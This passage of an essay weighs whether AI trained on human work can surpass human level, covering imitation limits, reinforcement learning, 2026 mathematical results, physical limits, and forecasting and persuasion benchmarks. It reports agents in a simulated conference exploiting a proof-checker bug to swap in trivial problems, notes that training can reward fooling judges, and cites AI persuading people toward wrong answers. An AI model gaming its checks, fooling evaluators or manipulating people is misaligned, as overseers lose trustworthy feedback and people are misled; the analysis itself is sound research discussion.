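5. So, unless something stops the process, both G and H will far exceed human levels.

If each machine is 10% better than its maker, G passes a hundred times the human level after 49 generations. If the desired level of H requires a thousandfold increase in G, reaching that level takes 73 generations. The proportionality in step 2 is a strong assumption, and the argument fails if each gain makes the next one much smaller.

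Step 4, the claim that capacity H increases with capacity G, replaces the earlier appeal to general intelligence. Chalmers does not think it holds for every capacity. He finds it more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy, and he warns that correlations found among people may not carry over to artificial systems. But he points out that the correlation has to hold only within some type of system that engineers can build, so a calculator's failure to reason is irrelevant if language models behave differently. G can also lead to H indirectly, as when a system that is superb at programming but knows no biology writes a program that learns biology.

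The studies of AI models give step 4 some support, because programming has so far improved along with most other abilities tested. They cannot show that this would continue if machines improved only their programming, since people were also trying to improve the other abilities in every model studied. Creating a specialist program is limited by the data available. A program that learns biology needs biological data, and if nobody has done the experiments, someone has to do them, which can mean waiting for cells to grow.

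## How machines trained on human work can surpass it

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, which suggests a reason why machines might stop near the human level. Training adjusts a model to predict what people will write next, so a model that predicted perfectly would write as people do, including their mistakes.

This imitation ceiling threatens Chalmers's extension premise. Chalmers bases the premise on extendible methods, which produce more intelligent systems when engineers improve them. He considers that human-level AI might not come from such a method if people are already as intelligent as anything can be, if they are at a local peak from which no easy path leads upwards, or if the human ability to create intelligence runs out at exactly the human level. He finds these suggestions implausible, and the last would be an odd coincidence without some explanation. Imitation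 provides one, because a limit set by human data would be at the human level.

Chalmers thinks machine learning is probably extendible. But pure imitation has the same drawback as brain emulation, because a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. Scaling laws imply only that larger models will predict human text more accurately.

Even so, the ceiling on pure imitation is above the human level. A chemist who reports a melting point read it off a thermometer, but a model that predicts the number has to work it out. Perfectly predicting human text would therefore take far more ability than writing it. But we can conclude little from this about actual models, which predict imperfectly and still have to surpass the people they learned from.

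### Averaging out individual errors

A model can outplay the people it imitates if those people make different mistakes from one another. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small language models to continue written records of games on the website Lichess between players below a certain rating. They gave the models no board, rules or player ratings, and counted a game as lost if a model failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. The model trained on games between players rated up to 1000 still played at about 1500, as did the one trained on players rated up to 1300.

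To see how this is possible, suppose that k players produced the data. In a position x, a perfect imitator chooses the move y with probability

f(y|x) = (1/k) × (f₁(y|x) + f₂(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x))

where fᵢ(y|x) is the probability that player i would choose it. This amounts to picking one of the players at random for each move. The average quality of the imitator's moves is then the average of the players', which cannot be better than the best player's. So far, the ceiling holds.

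Zhang and colleagues got a model to play better than the players it learned from by lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely output. At a temperature of 1, the model picks moves with the probabilities it has learned. Near 0, it almost always picks the most likely move. Suppose each player finds the best move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of six blunders, each 10% of the time. The model would play the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, but almost every time near 0. In effect, the players vote on each move, and the blunders split the remaining votes. Voting also helps when the players have different strengths, as long as those who do not know the right move choose more or less at random.

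If most players would make the same mistake, however, voting makes the model make it every time. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that its data were not varied enough. They measured how much players' choices varied in common positions and found less variety when they included stronger players. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes extra random mistakes, but that such mistakes don't explain the difference between 1500 and 2000 players. If 1500 players instead lack knowledge, voting cannot help, because none of the voters has it.

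Averaging therefore helps only up to a point. More games make the vote more accurate, but they don't change what the players would choose. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can devise solutions a human expert could not. A rating of 1500 is also more than a thousand points below the best human players. The effect may matter more for breadth, since a model that learns law from lawyers and scan reading from radiologists can combine abilities that no single author had.

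### Learning from search

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, had nobody to imitate. Its neural network looks at a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Training repeats a loop:

1. In each position, the program explores many possible continuations, concentrating on moves that the network favours or that have turned out well so far.
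2. It plays a move that looks good after this search, which is usually better than the network's first guess.
3. Once the program has played many games against itself, training adjusts the network to favour the search's choices at first glance and to predict the actual winners.
4. The improved network guides the next round of search, which therefore finds better moves for the same effort.

The third step is a form of distillation, which means training a network to reproduce quickly what originally took more computation. A human player does something similar when she spends an evening working out a difficult position and remembers the conclusion, so she can start from it the next time she sees the position.

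This loop does not refer to human play, so there is no reason for improvement to stop at the human level. The rules determine who won, however strong the players become. The method is extendible in Chalmers's sense, at least within a game.

Developers would like to do the same with language models, partly because they may run out of human text, a problem Genewein and colleagues call the data wall. Models have been growing faster than the supply of useful new text, and one estimate they cite is that the supply will run out within the decade. A model can write as much text as anyone wants, but there is some evidence that models trained naively on their own output stop improving and can get worse.

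Genewein and colleagues think a shortage of data may slow progress without stopping it. Search may help make up for the missing data. A model that works on a problem for an hour often gives a better answer than it would in a second, and developers can train the next model to give the better answer straight away. Genewein and colleagues also expect simulated environments to supply experience that no person has written down. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, for example, learned from a huge set of automatically generated tasks, and a program selected which attempts it should learn from.

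These methods all depend on telling better outputs from worse ones. This is easy in Go, where the rules determine who won, but harder with essays. Developers have therefore concentrated on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer.

### Practice on checkable answers

In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model might attempt a mathematics problem sixteen times. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward r of 1 or 0. A popular method then scores attempt i against the rest of the group:

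Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. If four of the sixteen attempts succeed, r̄ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and the others less likely.

Reinforcement learning does not require anyone to demonstrate a solution, so the model might discover methods that no person has used. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this was mostly not happening. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original "base" models caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts.

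An invented example with two problems shows how both results can be true:

| | Chance per attempt, before training | Chance per attempt, after | Solved within 100 attempts, before | Solved within 100 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 5% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| Problem B | 1% | 0% | 63% | 0% |
| Average | 3% | 45% | 81% | 50% |

Training has made the model far more reliable on the first problem and removed its rare successes on the second. In one of the real comparisons, the base model was about 9 points ahead of the trained model when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues also read solutions to some of the hardest problems to check that the base models had not just guessed. Of 25 such problems that a base model answered correctly in one set, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. They concluded that reinforcement learning mostly helps a model choose among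 solutions it could already produce. Distillation from a stronger model did add new kinds of reasoning, but it cannot explain how a machine would surpass every available teacher.

The scoring formula suggests why. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if all sixteen attempts fail, every reward equals the average and every score is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problems that are beyond it. The paper's remedy also needs a teacher model, which writes out solutions to a few problems at the edge of the learner's ability before each round of training. This raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points on average, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning slightly reduced it.

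Partial credit can replace the teacher. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted puzzles from an old computer game into an invented programming language. A small model failed every puzzle in one family, even with 128 attempts at each, and ordinary training, which rewarded only complete solutions, didn't help. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for each test its programs passed. After this warm-up, they went back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 training steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose sharply to nearly 100%. In related experiments, trained models did fairly well on harder versions of familiar problems but badly on problems that needed a quite different kind of solution.

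Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, studied what a model learns from reinforcement learning. They trained a model from scratch on a game of replacing strings of letters, so they knew everything it had seen. If the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The hardest problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within the space allowed. The original model solved no problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each problem. After reinforcement learning on easier levels, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts that were not in its original training data, such as going straight from "bae" to "a", and reused them across problems.

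A second method, which trained the model to copy only its own successful attempts, worked less well. A successful attempt may contain an invalid step that did no harm, and the model learns to copy that step too. Reinforcement learning also uses the failed attempts, so it discourages steps that are more common in failures than in successes.

These experiments refute the claim that reinforcement learning can never add anything, though the additions may be rare in practice. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 publicly released models with the models they were trained from. Nearly all the improvement came from finishing within the length limit or from being right more often on problems the original model could sometimes solve. Problems that the original model got wrong in all eight attempts contributed at most 2.1 percentage points.

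On long tasks, a model can gain a new ability by becoming more reliable at steps it could already do some of the time. Suppose a proof needs a hundred steps, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. Its chance of completing the proof is one in 10¹⁰⁰, so no practical number of attempts would be enough. If training on shorter problems raises its success rate per step to 99%, it will complete the proof 37% of the time.

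This assumes that a model can combine steps it has practised separately, which small models often cannot do. In *OMEGA* (2025), models mastered each skill in a pair of mathematical skills but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed both. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that a model that had seen examples of two-part problems could learn to solve problems with three to five parts, but that reinforcement learning brought no improvement without such examples. Results for small models may not hold for the largest ones, though. Genewein and colleagues note that the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, have begun to use at least as much computation as learning from human text.

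### The mathematical results of 2026

Famous open problems are a good test of whether machines trained on human work can surpass it, because the training data cannot contain their solutions. AI systems solved several of these problems in 2026.

The unit distance problem is to find the most pairs among n points on a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that a suitable square grid is close to the best arrangement, which would mean that the number of pairs can grow only slightly faster than n. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The model found an infinite family of arrangements in which the number of pairs grows at least as fast as n^(1+δ), for some fixed δ > 0.

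Nine outside mathematicians verified and shortened the proof, according to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*. In their companion paper, Alon, Bloom and colleagues generalised the result somewhat and traced its crucial ideas to earlier work by other mathematicians. Smithsonian Magazine reports that OpenAI published a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original output, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how the model found the proof.

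Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine mathematicians, thought AI systems have an edge because they can try every known method and persist with difficult work for longer than people can. Several of the mathematicians noted that a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been much richer than a counterexample, since such proofs usually need new insights.

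The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to send each point to another point. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks space around each point. Where it is not zero, the map can be reversed locally. The conjecture held that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the whole map. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions in July 2026. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts that he found it with the company's Fable 5 model. His announcement credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question.

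Anyone can check this counterexample with algebra, by computing the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed it using Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. Others published checks in Lean, a similar program, on the day of the announcement. The mathematician Terence Tao observed in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

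Genewein and colleagues also list an AI-constructed proof from OpenAI about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that when an external force acts on the fluid, a solution can "blow up", meaning that some quantity in it grows without limit in a finite time.

The imitation ceiling therefore does not hold for mathematics. Averaging cannot explain these results, because there were no human solutions to average, and the unit distance conjecture had stood for 80 years. Saying that the base models could already have produced these proofs given enough attempts also means little, because even choosing words at random would succeed with an astronomical number of attempts, as Yue and colleagues themselves observe.

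The results do not show which training method was responsible for them. They also do not show that machines can do mathematics without people, since people chose the problems and developed the theories around them.

### Whether machines only recombine human ideas

A machine might prove theorems that no person could and still depend on people for its concepts. Genewein and colleagues call this possibility the abstraction barrier. The hypothesis comes from one of them, Alexander Lerchner, who argues that computation alone cannot discover basic concepts, because only an agent with experiences can connect symbols to the physical world. On this view, AI systems might be faster than people and have better memories, but they would still think with concepts that people had invented.

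Genewein and colleagues imagine a model that trains on as much text as today's models do, but whose scientific texts all date from before Newton. Its training text would include no calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics.

They are probably right, but a person who had read only those texts would not have got there either. It took people centuries, along with new instruments and experiments. A fairer comparison would let the model run experiments and build on its own results for a comparable amount of work. Demis Hassabis has suggested a less demanding test, which is to give a system the information Einstein had in the early 1900s and see whether it comes up with general relativity. In 2025 he said no system could pass it.

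The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes between combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing way of thinking and creating a new one. Genewein and colleagues place AI's achievements so far mostly in the first two categories, including automated proofs and Move 37, which surprised expert commentators when AlphaGo played it in 2016. The unit distance proof also fits these categories, since it applied known tools to a problem where nobody had expected them to work. The Jacobian counterexample likewise answers a question that people had posed using their own concepts. Better evidence against the barrier would be a concept that a machine introduced and mathematicians adopted because it made other problems easier.

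There is also some evidence against Lerchner's claim that computation alone cannot discover concepts. AlphaZero trained without any human games, so whatever patterns it uses to evaluate a position came from its own play. The shortcuts that Abdulsalam and colleagues found were also a modest kind of abstraction. But in both cases, people had supplied a small world with exact rules.

Nobody supplies such rules for physics or biology, where a new concept has to come from observations and agree with later ones. The mathematical results can't show whether machines can form concepts this way, because mathematics needs no observations. Genewein and colleagues add that experiments are limited by how fast chemicals react and organisms grow. Even a machine that could form new concepts might therefore make scientific progress no faster than its experiments allowed. They also think that many copies of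 a machine working together could far surpass people, even if each copy was limited to human concepts.

### Feedback above the human level

AlphaZero could keep improving because the rules of the game always determined who had won. Genewein and colleagues doubt that anyone has an equivalent for intelligence in general, and call this the evaluation problem. Developers need feedback that is fast and plentiful, covers a wide range of abilities, and stays accurate when the machine is better than the people who would otherwise judge its work. Without such feedback, improvement may stall, or the machine may get better at passing the test instead of doing the task.

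Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

A working proof checker gives nearly ideal feedback on formal proofs. The steps in a difficult proof are no harder to check than those in an elementary one; there are just far more of them. Checking them takes no mathematical talent, so the checker works however capable the prover is. People only have to make sure that the checker is sound and that the formal statement means what they think it means. Formal checking therefore solves the evaluation problem for the correctness of proofs, but there is no comparable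 way to check whether a theorem was worth proving.

Most work is harder to check than a proof. Programmers can test a program, but the tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. Finding out whether a new drug works takes years of trials. A company can try only one strategy at a time, and may succeed by luck. For a legal opinion or a history of the Ottoman Empire, there is little to check against except other people's judgement.

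Skills that a model learns on checkable tasks may carry over to other tasks. Most of the models that Yang tested had trained almost entirely on mathematics. Among the sixteen whose original versions had enough room to finish their answers, greater reliability raised scores on physics problems by about 3 percentage points on average. This gain in a different subject is real but small, and physics problems also have definite answers and involve a lot of mathematics.

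People can recognise good work that they could not have produced, just as many readers who could never write a novel can tell a good one from a bad one. Human judges could therefore probably train a machine to write somewhat better than people do. But this training also rewards whatever fools the judges, and a more capable machine will find more ways to fool them. Genewein and colleagues suggest having AI systems create tests and help to mark them, or measuring machines by open-ended goals such as scientific progress, although feedback on such goals is sparse and slow. If none of these methods works well enough, machines could become far better than people at mathematics and much of programming while remaining near the human level at work that only people can judge.

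## How much room there is above the human level

Even with perfect feedback, machines could far surpass people only if much better performance is possible. The brain might already be close to the limit of what physics allows, or people might already do some tasks about as well as they can be done. Simple arithmetic gives strong reason to doubt the first possibility. The second is harder to test, and two computer scientists have proposed forecasting and persuasion as examples of such tasks.

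### Brains and computers as hardware

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom points out how slow the brain's components are. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor completes about 2 billion cycles. Computers differ from brains in other ways too:

| | Human brain | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Top switching rate | About 200 times a second | About 2 billion times a second |
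| Signal speed | Up to about 120 metres a second | About 200 million metres a second in optical fibre |
| Size | About 1.5 kilograms | As large as its owner can power and cool |
| Items available at once | A handful | About a million tokens in some language models |
| Time to produce another trained one | About 20 years | Minutes |

A nerve signal needs at least 1.25 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light travels 250 kilometres through optical fibre in that time, so the opposite ends of a computer that wide could exchange signals as quickly as the two sides of a brain.

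Machines do not think ten million times faster than people just because their components switch ten million times faster than neurons. A person can recognise a face in about half a second, which leaves time for only about a hundred neurons to fire one after another. The brain manages this because billions of neurons work at once, whereas a large language model may need hundreds of billions of operations to produce a single word. Machines still have a large speed advantage in practice. Genewein and colleagues note that current models can take in several books in seconds, while someone who reads 250 words a minute needs six hours to read one novel.

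Copying may matter more than speed. A model with a trillion adjustable values, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. A 10-gigabit connection can send that to another computer in about 13 minutes. Each running copy needs its own chips, but it can include whatever the original has learned on a job so far, and its owner can pause, store and restart it.

Computers' greater capacity for information may also be a disadvantage. Genewein and colleagues describe an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people form compact ideas about the world because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine that can handle all the information in full may never need such ideas, and so may never form them. Language models do pick up many human abstractions from text, but nobody knows whether that is enough.

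### Organisations made of copies

Suppose a company owns a model that is exactly as good as a competent engineer. Ten thousand copies are no cleverer than one, but they can share what they learn directly. Each copy works on a different job. A computer calculates how each job should change the model's weights, as in ordinary training, then averages the changes and applies the result to every copy. After a month, each copy has learned from ten thousand months of work, or more than 800 years. Engineers have to teach each other by talking and writing manuals, and much of what they know never reaches anyone else.

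Models now learn mostly during training and not while they work, which Genewein and colleagues count among their clear limitations. Records of another agent's actions can also mislead a learner. For example, in films of someone who knows the combination to a safe, every number she enters opens the door. A learner that merely imitated her might enter any number and expect the same result.

If effective computation keeps growing tenfold a year, then in ten years a company could run ten billion copies of an AI system, more than the number of people alive, for every copy it can run today.

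Many workers would have to coordinate. Ten workers form 45 pairs, but ten thousand form about 50 million, and if every pair had to confer, they would have no time left for other work. A hierarchy in which each manager has ten subordinates needs only four levels below the top to reach ten thousand workers, but managers summarise what they pass on and leave out details that others may need.

Some work also has to happen in order. If a fraction s of a project cannot be divided, n workers finish it faster than one worker by a factor of

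1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

When s, the share of the work that can't be divided, is 5%, a hundred workers finish about 17 times as fast as one, and a million finish only 20 times as fast. Running every copy at ten times the speed would also shorten the indivisible part, unless it involves a physical wait, such as for concrete to set.

Copies also share blind spots, and voting cannot correct a mistake that all the voters make, as with the chess players whose games trained a language model. Giving the copies different information or instructions would help somewhat, but they would still have the same training.

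Human organisations face most of these problems too, and they also lose effort to rivalry and to people who keep useful information to themselves. Copies of one model might cooperate better, although the cheating by agents at the simulated mathematics conference suggests that this isn't guaranteed. Genewein and colleagues still expect collectives to take AI past the human level, which seems right to the extent that a task can be divided.

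### Energy and the speed of light

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat,

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, this is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second (Herculano-Houzel's estimate is 25 watts). That is enough to erase nearly 7 × 10²¹ bits a second at the minimum energy per bit.

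Comparing this with what a brain does requires knowing how many bits an operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses a figure of about ten. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and returns one, which loses eight bits, and the intermediate steps lose a few more. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, Carlsmith's central figure, the minimum power is 3 × 10⁻⁵ watts, and the brain uses almost 700,000 times that. At 10²¹ FLOP per second, the minimum would be 30 watts, so a brain that runs on 20 watts could not perform that many operations of this kind.

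On the central figure, physics would allow a device that computes as much as a brain on a tiny fraction of the power. But Landauer's bound only sets a minimum energy for erasing bits, and doesn't limit what a machine can achieve with them. For example, finding a name among a million means reading about 500,000 names on average if you start at the beginning, but only about 20 if the list is alphabetical and you keep halving the range. Energy limits don't account for this difference between methods. The bound also doesn't apply to reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, though nobody has built a large computer that way.

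*Scaling, Scarcity, and the Physical Reality of AI Progress* compares the brain's 20 watts with the gigawatts used by data centres, and suggests that AI may be reaching physical limits by brute force. The comparison is misleading because a data centre does far more work than one brain. Forethought estimates that current chips perform about 10¹³ FLOP per joule. At that rate, a gigawatt would support 10²² FLOP per second, enough for ten million brains by Carlsmith's central estimate. The same power would run 50 million real brains. By these figures, the brain is about five times as efficient, before counting the electricity a data centre uses for cooling.

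Forethought's estimate of the room left for AI covers software and manufacturing as well as energy. It measures improvement in effective computation:

| Source of improvement | Room left | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 10¹² | Learning more efficiently than a person does |
| Chip design | 10⁶ | From 10¹³ FLOP per joule to about 3 × 10¹⁹, near Landauer's limit |
| Chip production on Earth | 10⁵ | AI's share of electricity up 100-fold, energy supply up 3,000-fold with solar power |
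| Production using all the Sun's energy | A further 10⁹ | Solar collectors in space |

Together these come to 10²³ on Earth, or 10³² using all the Sun's output. Forethought calls the work a rough research note and leaves out obstacles such as regulation and diminishing returns, which might stop progress much sooner.

The software figure is the least certain. Forethought assumes that a future model, "GPT-6", will take 10²⁹ operations to train, which is 10⁵ times the 10²⁴ in a human lifetime of learning. It then multiplies that gap by between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰ because human learning is far from ideal. For example, people spend little of their lives in focused study, and their brains evolved through blind search. But most of Anthropic's 2026 models took under 10²⁶ operations. If one treats those models as roughly equal to a person, the gap shrinks to 10² and the total room for software improvement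 to between 10⁶ and 10¹², because engineers have already made some of the possible gains.

No one knows how much such factors would increase intelligence. If the scaling law for language models held over a factor of 10¹², far beyond the range of any experiment, the gap between a model's error and the lowest possible error would shrink 64-fold. But the same reduction in error can bring a large or a small gain in ability.

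The speed of light limits how large a single mind could usefully be. Light takes about 43 milliseconds to travel the Earth's diameter, during which a processor completes roughly 85 million cycles. A planet-sized computer would therefore have to do most of its thinking locally, as an organisation does. Physics also limits how fast matter can compute and how much information a given space can hold, but present machines are so far from these limits that they don't matter in practice yet.

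### What more thinking cannot supply

For some problems, the work required grows too fast for any computer. A van that has to visit n addresses and return can take (n − 1)!/2 different routes. For 20 addresses this is about 6 × 10¹⁶, and for 60 it is close to the number of atoms in the observable universe. Some methods avoid checking every route, but all known methods that guarantee finding the shortest one still take exponentially more time as addresses are added, in the worst case. If each extra address doubled the work, Forethought's whole factor of 10²³ would allow only 76 more addresses.

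A delivery company doesn't need the guarantee, though. A method from 1976 always finds a route at most 50% longer than the shortest, provided that detours never save distance, and later methods usually get within a few per cent. Real problems are also often easier than the worst case. In 2006 researchers found a tour of 85,900 points and proved that it was the shortest possible. Similarly, no chess program can work through every possible game, yet many beat every human.

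Approximation doesn't help when only the exact answer is useful. A guess at a 128-bit encryption key is useless even if 127 of the bits are right, and a computer that tried 10²² keys a second would take about a billion years to try them all. This limit holds only as long as nobody finds a shortcut. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about the minimum time needed to solve certain hard problems.

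Chaos limits prediction differently, by making small measurement errors grow exponentially. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by about 20 days. In practice the gain is smaller, because errors at the scale of single gusts grow much faster. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at around two weeks. A better mind cannot supply precision that the measurements lack, but it may find ways to manage without the prediction, as people do when they build a flood wall without knowing when the flood will come.

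Other information may not exist yet. *Lab vs. Life* uses the example of self-driving cars, which were slow to arrive because companies had to gather data on real roads. Intelligence can reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose one of a thousand chemicals stops a reaction. Finding it by testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average, but a chemist who can test mixtures and rule out half the candidates each time needs only ten. If each test takes a month, though, the answer still takes ten months. For this reason, Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* asks whether a shortage of very able workers is really what holds technology back.

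All these limits also apply to people, and none of them lies at the human level in particular. Someone who expects machines to stop near that level on some task has to argue that people are already close to the limit for that task.

### Forecasting as a proposed ceiling

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams with simple software. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They accept that machines far surpass people at chess but think human limitations rarely matter as much in real tasks. They argue that much of the error in forecasting is irreducible because events depend partly on chance, and that good forecasters are already near the minimum.

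A common way of scoring forecasts shows how this could be true. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the event's true probability is q and the forecast is p, the average score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

No forecaster can reduce the first term, which is 0.24 when q is 60%. A person who says 65% will score 0.2425 on average, so a perfect forecaster would beat her by only 0.0025. If experts are usually this close to q, a superintelligent forecaster would score only slightly better than they do.

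However, the "true probability" of an election result, unlike that of a fair coin toss, depends on what the forecaster knows. A machine can read far more polls, local newspapers and public messages, which number in the millions, than a team of people can. Its irreducible error may therefore be well below that of a person with a week to read.

The forecasting website Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. In spring 2026 the professionals answered 99 questions; *FutureEval spring results* gives the number of vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter as a typical topic. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the bots' average score against the professionals, where zero is a tie:

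| Period | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Bots rose just as quickly in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one bot came 37th of 551 in the summer of 2025. A year later, AI systems took first and second place, the first time an AI had won, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026), by the news agency AFP. The forecaster Robert de Neufville had written in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he accepts that they are now close, though he has been working with an AI forecasting company.

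A tie between the bots and the professionals could mean that both have reached the same limit, or that the bots are overtaking the professionals. The speed of the bots' rise makes the second explanation somewhat more likely, but the change from spring to summer was too small to mean anything. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, which implies a margin of error of about six points either way. The bots could therefore have been several points better or worse than the professionals without the comparison revealing it.

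Some evidence suggests that the professionals had not reached a limit. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, so at least some bots had room to improve. Larger teams of bots did worse, and all 274 together scored −12.08, which suggests that the choice of forecasters still matters a good deal.

A second comparison has a different weakness. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate. On some questions, forecasters saw the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the forecasters on the benchmark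 scored worse than the price they were given, and that none, including the superforecasters' median, reliably beat it. Two forecasters who stay close to the market price will tie whatever their ability.

A machine appears to have clearly beaten analysts at forecasting company earnings, but analysts are a poor test of the human limit. *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the start-up Samaya's system beat analysts' estimates 40 times out of 50, which would happen by luck about once in 84,000 attempts if each contest were an independent coin toss. However, companies often steer analysts towards low estimates, and most large American companies earn more than analysts estimate in a typical quarter, so someone could win fairly often by adding a little to every estimate.

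More questions would help distinguish a ceiling from a crossing, as would the new round of superforecasts that the institute planned for late 2026. If newer models stopped improving at forecasting but kept improving at other tasks, a ceiling would become more likely. Researchers could also average the forecasts of people and machines. If the average clearly beat both, neither group could have been at the limit.

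Real events happen only once, so nobody can observe their true probabilities. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes an experiment that avoids this problem by asking AI systems to forecast games of Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can replay a saved game many times to see how often each outcome occurs, and could then measure how far people and machines are from the best possible forecast, at least in the game. The experiment's main purpose is to test questions about cause and effect, since researchers can change one thing in a saved game and see what follows. About a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this party wins, will the market crash?") than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that it was probably still behind the best people.

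Alexander also reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, within the year, and it did so. One surprise might be bad luck, but a forecaster could correct for errors that keep going in the same direction. In forecasting, at least, it is therefore possible to do better than both the best humans and the best AIs.

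### Persuasion as a proposed ceiling

At first, AI also seemed about as persuasive as people. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and concluded that models could match people, though results depended heavily on the set-up. Some later comparisons favoured AI but were not quite fair. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots shifted views on immigration by 0.203 points on the study's scale, compared with 0.135 for a human advocate, but the advocate appeared in a video of at most a minute and could not respond to participants.

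*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders who earned money for succeeding. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers while chatting with a persuader who wanted them to choose a particular answer, sometimes a wrong one. They chose that answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with a person. When the answer was wrong, the figures were 45.7% and 35.4%. Claude's advantage shrank over repeated questions, apparently because quiz takers learned to distrust it.

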